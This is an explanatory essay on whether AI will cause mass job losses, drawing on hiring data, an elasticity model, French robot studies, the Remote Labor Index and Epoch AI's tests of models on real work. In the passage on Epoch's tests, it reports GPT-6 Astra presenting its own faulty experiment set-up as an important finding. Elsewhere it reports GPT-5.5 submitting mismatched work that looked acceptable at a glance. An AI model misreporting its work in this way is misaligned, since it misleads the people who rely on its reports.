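Low unemployment doesn't rule out an effect of AI on hiring. A graduate who can't find an office job may work in a shop, return to university or give up looking, and none of these raises the unemployment rate. Even a change in hiring that outweighed every layoff employers blame on AI would barely show in official figures.

In October employers hired at a monthly rate of 3.4% of all jobs and dismissed people at a rate of 1%, according to Irwin. With roughly 1.6 million layoffs a month, these rates imply about 5.4 million hires. Employers blamed AI for an average of about 13,000 announced job cuts a month from January to November. If the number of hires fell by 0.25% and nothing else changed, employment would fall by about as much.

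Companies can also shrink quickly without layoffs. About 2.1% of employees quit their jobs in October. At that rate, a firm of 1,000 people that replaced nobody would be down to about 775 after a year. Office workers may quit less often than average, especially in a weak market, but a firm whose AI gradually takes over more tasks can usually wait for people to leave, much as Klarna did.

This gives Droege's charge some support. AI that improves over months doesn't explain very well why a company would dismiss a tenth of its staff in one day. Pressure from investors, falling profits or a large bill for data centres would explain it better. The first two suggest right-sizing, while the third could mean a budget shift. AI could still explain some sudden cuts, such as when a new system takes over half of a support department's enquiries within weeks.

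Employment records can't show how many companies were "washing" layoffs with AI. They don't include employers' motives, and AI-attributed layoffs are too few to stand out in national figures. The ADP data also stop in June 2026, a month after AI-attributed cuts peaked, so they would miss many of the departures that followed.

Young people's employment fell mainly because employers didn't hire them, so the fall doesn't show that Snap or Block told the truth about its layoffs. Even if either company exaggerated AI's role, AI could still be harming jobs. The people most likely to have lost work to AI so far are in their early twenties, and many of them were never hired by the companies that would once have employed them.

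## Could AI still cause an employment "apocalypse"?

AI could still destroy a very large number of jobs, and none of Droege's three reasons rules that out. His point about reliability was the strongest when he spoke in April 2026, but AI has improved so fast since then that this point is now much weaker. Mass unemployment in the next year or two still looks unlikely. The outlook is less certain for entry-level office jobs and for the demand for human work over several decades.

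Even if every company that blamed AI for a layoff in 2026 was lying, AI could still take over the same kind of work by 2030.

### Three meanings of "apocalypse"

Droege gave no number or date, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. "Apocalypse" could mean mass unemployment, a collapse of entry-level office work, or a long fall in the demand for human labour.

A reasonable threshold for mass unemployment caused by AI is a US unemployment rate that stays above 10% for at least a year, mainly because of AI. Unemployment has not stayed that high for a year, for any reason, since the Great Depression. With a labour force of roughly 170 million and unemployment at 4% in November 2026, reaching 10% would require about 10 million more people to be looking for work. Not all of them would have to be laid off. US employers hire about 5.4 million people a month, so if hiring fell by 16% for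 a year and nothing else changed, about 10 million fewer people would find jobs. In practice, the effect would be smaller because fewer employees would quit, but unemployment could still rise a lot without any company mentioning AI in a layoff announcement.

Entry-level office work could collapse while unemployment stayed low. Employers might, for example, hire half as many beginners for these jobs as they otherwise would. Payroll records already show a smaller decline in employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI, and AI probably explains part of it.

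A gradual fall in demand for human labour would happen over decades, as AI became able to do more of what people do. Employers would need fewer hours of human work or would pay less for them. Some people would retire early or stop looking for work, and others would accept lower wages, so most of the fall might not show up in the unemployment rate. The share of adults in work and their pay would be better measures.

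### Why competition doesn't settle the number of jobs

Droege expected companies that use AI to put pressure on companies that don't. He is probably right, but that helps predict which companies will employ people, not how many people they will employ in total. The total depends largely on how much more customers buy when a product gets cheaper, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 0.5%, and if it is 1.5, sales rise by about 1.5%.

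A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that labour is a firm's only cost, that the wage is w, and that each worker produces A units. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of a unit, which is w/A. Customers buy a quantity Q = k × (w/A)^(−ε), where ε is the elasticity and k is a constant for the size of the market. The number of workers the industry needs is Q/A, which works out as k × w^(−ε) × A^(ε−1). If AI raises A, while k and w stay the same, then:

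new employment ÷ old employment = (new productivity ÷ old productivity)^(ε−1)

Suppose AI lets each accountant do 25% more work, and the price of accounting falls by 20% as a result (1/1.25 = 0.8). If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, clients buy about 12% more accounting. That is less than the 25% more each accountant can do, so employment falls by 11%. If the elasticity is 1.5, clients buy about 40% more and employment rises by 12%.

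| Rise in output per worker | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −11% | No change | +12% |
| Twofold | −29% | No change | +41% |
| Tenfold | −68% | No change | +216% |

The same technology can therefore create jobs in one industry and destroy them in another. A household needs one tax return a year however cheap it becomes, so demand for tax returns is probably inelastic. Demand for software may be much more elastic, because many companies have ideas for programs they can't afford to build. In May 2026 Axios reported that job openings for software engineers on Indeed had risen by more than 18% in a year, while openings overall had fallen by 4.3%. This is consistent with elastic demand in the occupation where AI tools help most, but the rise started from a deep slump, and openings don't always lead to hires.

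The model makes strong assumptions. It treats AI as free and all workers as interchangeable, so it can't show a firm keeping its senior accountants and hiring no juniors. It also holds the elasticity constant, but as accounting gets cheaper, further price cuts probably add less and less demand, so the tenfold row is the least reliable. Finally, it assumes competition forces firms to pass on their savings. A firm with no competitors could keep its price the same, sell the same amount and manage with 20% fewer people. Here competition does help Droege's case, because lower prices bring in the extra customers.

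The model also covers only one industry. If clients spend 11% less on accounting, they can spend the savings on restaurants or childcare, which also employ people. This is a large part of why earlier automation did not leave most people permanently out of work. But the new jobs may be in another town, pay less or require different skills.

### French factories that bought robots

Industrial robots provide some evidence of how competition works in practice. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but they were mostly large and accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment.

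Total hours of work at firms that bought robots rose by 10.9%, and the value they added rose by 20%, compared with similar firms in the same industry and area. The share of that value that went to labour fell by 4.3 percentage points, even though the firms employed more people.

Competitors of the firms that adopted robots lost jobs. The economists compared firms in the same industry that faced more or less competition from robot users, depending on which products they sold. When the share of a firm's market held by competitors with robots was 10 percentage points higher, its employment fell by 2.5%, with a margin of error of about two points. Across an industry, a 20-point rise in robot adoption was associated with a 3.2% fall in employment, combining a 0.7% gain from the adopters' growth with a 3.9% loss from their competitors' decline.

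A researcher who looked only at firms with robots would have concluded that robots create jobs, and studies of firms that adopt AI could mislead in the same way. Droege's account of strong firms squeezing weak ones fits the French results well, and total employment in the affected French industries fell.

However, the firms that bought robots may have been the ones already about to grow. Acemoglu and colleagues also left out any jobs that higher productivity in one industry created in others, so the 3.2% is not an estimate for the French economy as a whole. A loss of that size over five years would hurt the people affected but would be far short of mass unemployment.

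### When AI can do every task

The elasticity model no longer applies if AI can do the whole job, because it requires that serving an extra customer always takes some human work. Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of an accountant's hours. Each accountant can then serve ten times as many clients, and with an elasticity of 1.5 the number of accountants more than triples. If AI can later do the last tenth, extra clients no longer create any work for accountants. Employment in an occupation could therefore rise for years as AI improves and then fall abruptly, so growth in the number of software engineers does not prove that their jobs are safe.

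The argument that other industries will create new jobs also fails if AI can do most of the work there. Clients who save money on accounting would then spend it on more AI services.

Economists usually reply that people will still find work wherever AI's advantage over them is smallest, as long as computing power is scarce and has more valuable uses. That may well be right, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay well. If AI can do an hour's work for $2, few employers will pay a person much more to do it. Work that customers want from a human being, such as care or live performance, would be an exception.

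Droege's prediction therefore depends more on how close AI is to doing whole jobs than on competition. His argument about reliability addresses how close it is.

### The Remote Labor Index

Scale AI helped create one of the best tests of that argument. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. The researchers came from Scale and the Center for AI Safety, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, was among the senior authors.

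Most of the projects were work that freelancers had already done for pay. Each came with the client's brief, the files needed and a professional's finished work, which had typically taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, about 29 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

Three people compared each AI agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work was at least as good as the professional's by this standard. The graders agreed with one another about 94% of the time.

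In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The professionals had charged $1,720 for those six, which were mostly cheap ones, and roughly $144,000 for the whole set. The graders found that 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality and 36% incomplete. One common fault was a truncated video, such as one that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

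Droege's argument looked very strong at that point, but by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were at about 21%.

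The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes in how the testers ran them. By July the testers were giving each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work and send it back for revision. Employers can use the same methods, so these gains are as relevant to jobs as gains from better models.

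The index does not show that AI can replace 41% of freelancers. It leaves out projects that require talking to a client or working in a team, and its projects come from only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. But it also includes a lot of 3D design, video and architecture, which are difficult for AI. The job of an office worker who mostly writes reports and updates spreadsheets may be easier to automate than the typical project in the index.

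The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. The models could finish some coding and digital art in minutes, where a person would need hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music. Employees therefore can't assume that a job is safe just because its tasks take a long time.

Cost was still an obstacle in the summer. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. It failed on most attempts, so if it had spent the whole budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same budget would come to about $360 per acceptable result, and Anthropic has since lowered its prices. Cost had also been a problem for some employers. Axios reported in May that Uber's chief operating officer found the company's AI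 costs "harder to justify".

### Who checks the work?

Even a very good success rate isn't enough when a mistake could cost $200,000, as in Droege's tax example. If AI makes that mistake for one client in a hundred, the expected cost is $2,000 per client, so it is worth paying an adviser to check every case. If it makes the mistake for one in ten thousand, the expected cost is $20 and the adviser's fee is harder to justify. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% shows that AI was still far from the reliability Droege had in mind, at least on varied and unfamiliar work.

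AI is also poor at noticing its own mistakes. An AI judge used by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A manager who only glanced at the work, or relied on another AI system to check it, could easily conclude that AI was ready to replace a department.

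But the need for a human check doesn't protect many jobs if checking is quick. The graders took an average of 11 minutes to judge work that had typically taken a professional more than 11 hours. A tax adviser would need longer, because the graders had the professional's version to compare against. Still, if an adviser can review in one hour what used to take ten, a firm needs far fewer advisers unless it finds many more clients. Droege's reliability argument is therefore a reason to expect some people, but not most, to keep their jobs.

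Scale was also selling help with this very problem, and the more successful companies like it are, the less Droege's reassurance is worth.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). These tasks are closer to ordinary office work than most projects in the Remote Labor Index.

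Epoch graded work by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra against the standards it sets for its staff, and the models met 65% of them on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision, and a person would have had to find and fix the mistakes, so the score doesn't mean that AI could replace 65% of the employees.

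Some mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported this as an important finding about the models. A good researcher would have suspected the set-up, but a busy manager reading only the conclusion might not have noticed the mistake.

In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

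These results support Droege better than the Remote Labor Index does. Epoch's tasks required more judgement and knowledge of how the organisation works, and no model could be left to do them alone. But Epoch is a small employer of AI researchers, and its standards may be higher than a typical office's.

The effect on jobs may also come suddenly. Hong and colleagues point out that an employer has to keep a person on a task until AI is good enough, and can then hand over the whole task at once. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and had begun to automate that step in its daily work. So progress from 30% to 80% on a task might change employment very little, while the next few improvements change it a lot.

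An occupation contains many tasks, though, and AI is unlikely to master them all in the same month. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Wharton business school professor Mollick (2026) judged the new model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. But Mollick added that using a computer is just one of many tasks in most jobs.

### Can people adapt?

Droege's advice to adapt is sensible for a single firm or employee, but it is a poor reason to expect enough jobs for everyone. If AI doubles what each accountant can do and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, 29% of the jobs disappear even if every accountant becomes an expert in AI. Those who learn fastest may keep their jobs, but their learning doesn't increase the total number of jobs.

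Adapting also takes time. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in little more than a year, while a degree usually takes three or four years. A student who chose to study animation in 2025 because AI was bad at it may graduate into a very different market. A middle-aged employee with a mortgage would find it even harder to recover from a wrong choice. Call-centre workers have faced a gentler decline, but many of those who found new office or sales jobs still took a pay cut.

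Anthropic is an example of adaptation going well. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours there for every hour employees worked. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. Human attention became the bottleneck. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would have taken half the working week, so employees built tools to monitor the agents instead.

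This is good evidence that people can remain useful alongside very capable AI, but it is less encouraging for beginners. Junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as the agents spread, and hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on technical expertise. People usually develop judgement by doing junior work under supervision. If most employers made the same change, too few people would gain the experience those employers were looking for, even though each employer might be acting sensibly.

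Anthropic is far from typical, because it makes the technology and has grown very quickly. The number of junior hires can also rise even as their share of a growing total falls.

Adapting stops helping workers once AI can do the work without a human partner. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people whose job was to do sums. Those people could learn other work that the calculator could not do. AI developers are trying to build systems with general abilities, which might also learn the new work, perhaps before the displaced workers did. That would undermine the usual lesson from history that new technology always creates new jobs for people.

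The argument depends on AI becoming general enough, and in late 2026 it wasn't. It also applies less to jobs that need a body, a licence or someone to hold responsible. But if AI becomes that general, following the advice to adapt will leave most people competing for the jobs AI can't do, and wages in those jobs may fall.

### What the forecasters expect

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. A year and a half later, unemployment was 4%, which counts against the shorter timeline but doesn't refute the longer one, which runs until 2030.

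Anthropic had not softened the warning a year later. Its co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference in May 2026 that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale. The same week, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Axios.

Altman's retreat modestly supports Droege, because Altman knew the technology well and change came more slowly than he expected. But he was admitting a mistake about timing, and a forecast that was too early in May 2026 could still come true in 2029. The best models have also improved a great deal since he spoke. Both men run companies that gain or lose from what the public believes about AI, so their changes of tone are weaker evidence than the payroll records.

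The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a better reason to expect slow change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations change much more slowly and will set the pace. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and on open-ended tasks, and Epoch's results fit this.

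This agrees with Droege's earlier remarks about how slowly large organisations adopt AI. Slow adoption makes sudden mass unemployment less likely, because thousands of employers would have to reorganise at about the same time to cause it. But his argument about competition suggests that sudden job losses are still possible. A new firm built around AI has no old organisation to change and can take customers from established firms. Those that adapt more slowly may lose more jobs at once.

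Slow change also does little to protect workers from a long fall in demand for labour. If organisations need 15 years to absorb AI that can do most office work, the same jobs disappear over 15 years. People would have more time to retire or retrain, which matters a great deal, but there might be no more work left at the end than if the change had been fast.

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI could do that much. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but changed position largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, so that progress may be a poor guide to how AI will do in management or sales.

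In a debate that Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through rapid self-improvement. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

If Patel is right, the elasticity model could stop working for most office jobs within four years, and even slow-moving employers would feel pressure soon afterwards. Erdil's estimate seems much less alarming, and under it Droege could be right for a long time. But a graduate who started an office job at 22 in 2026 would be only 36 in 2040.
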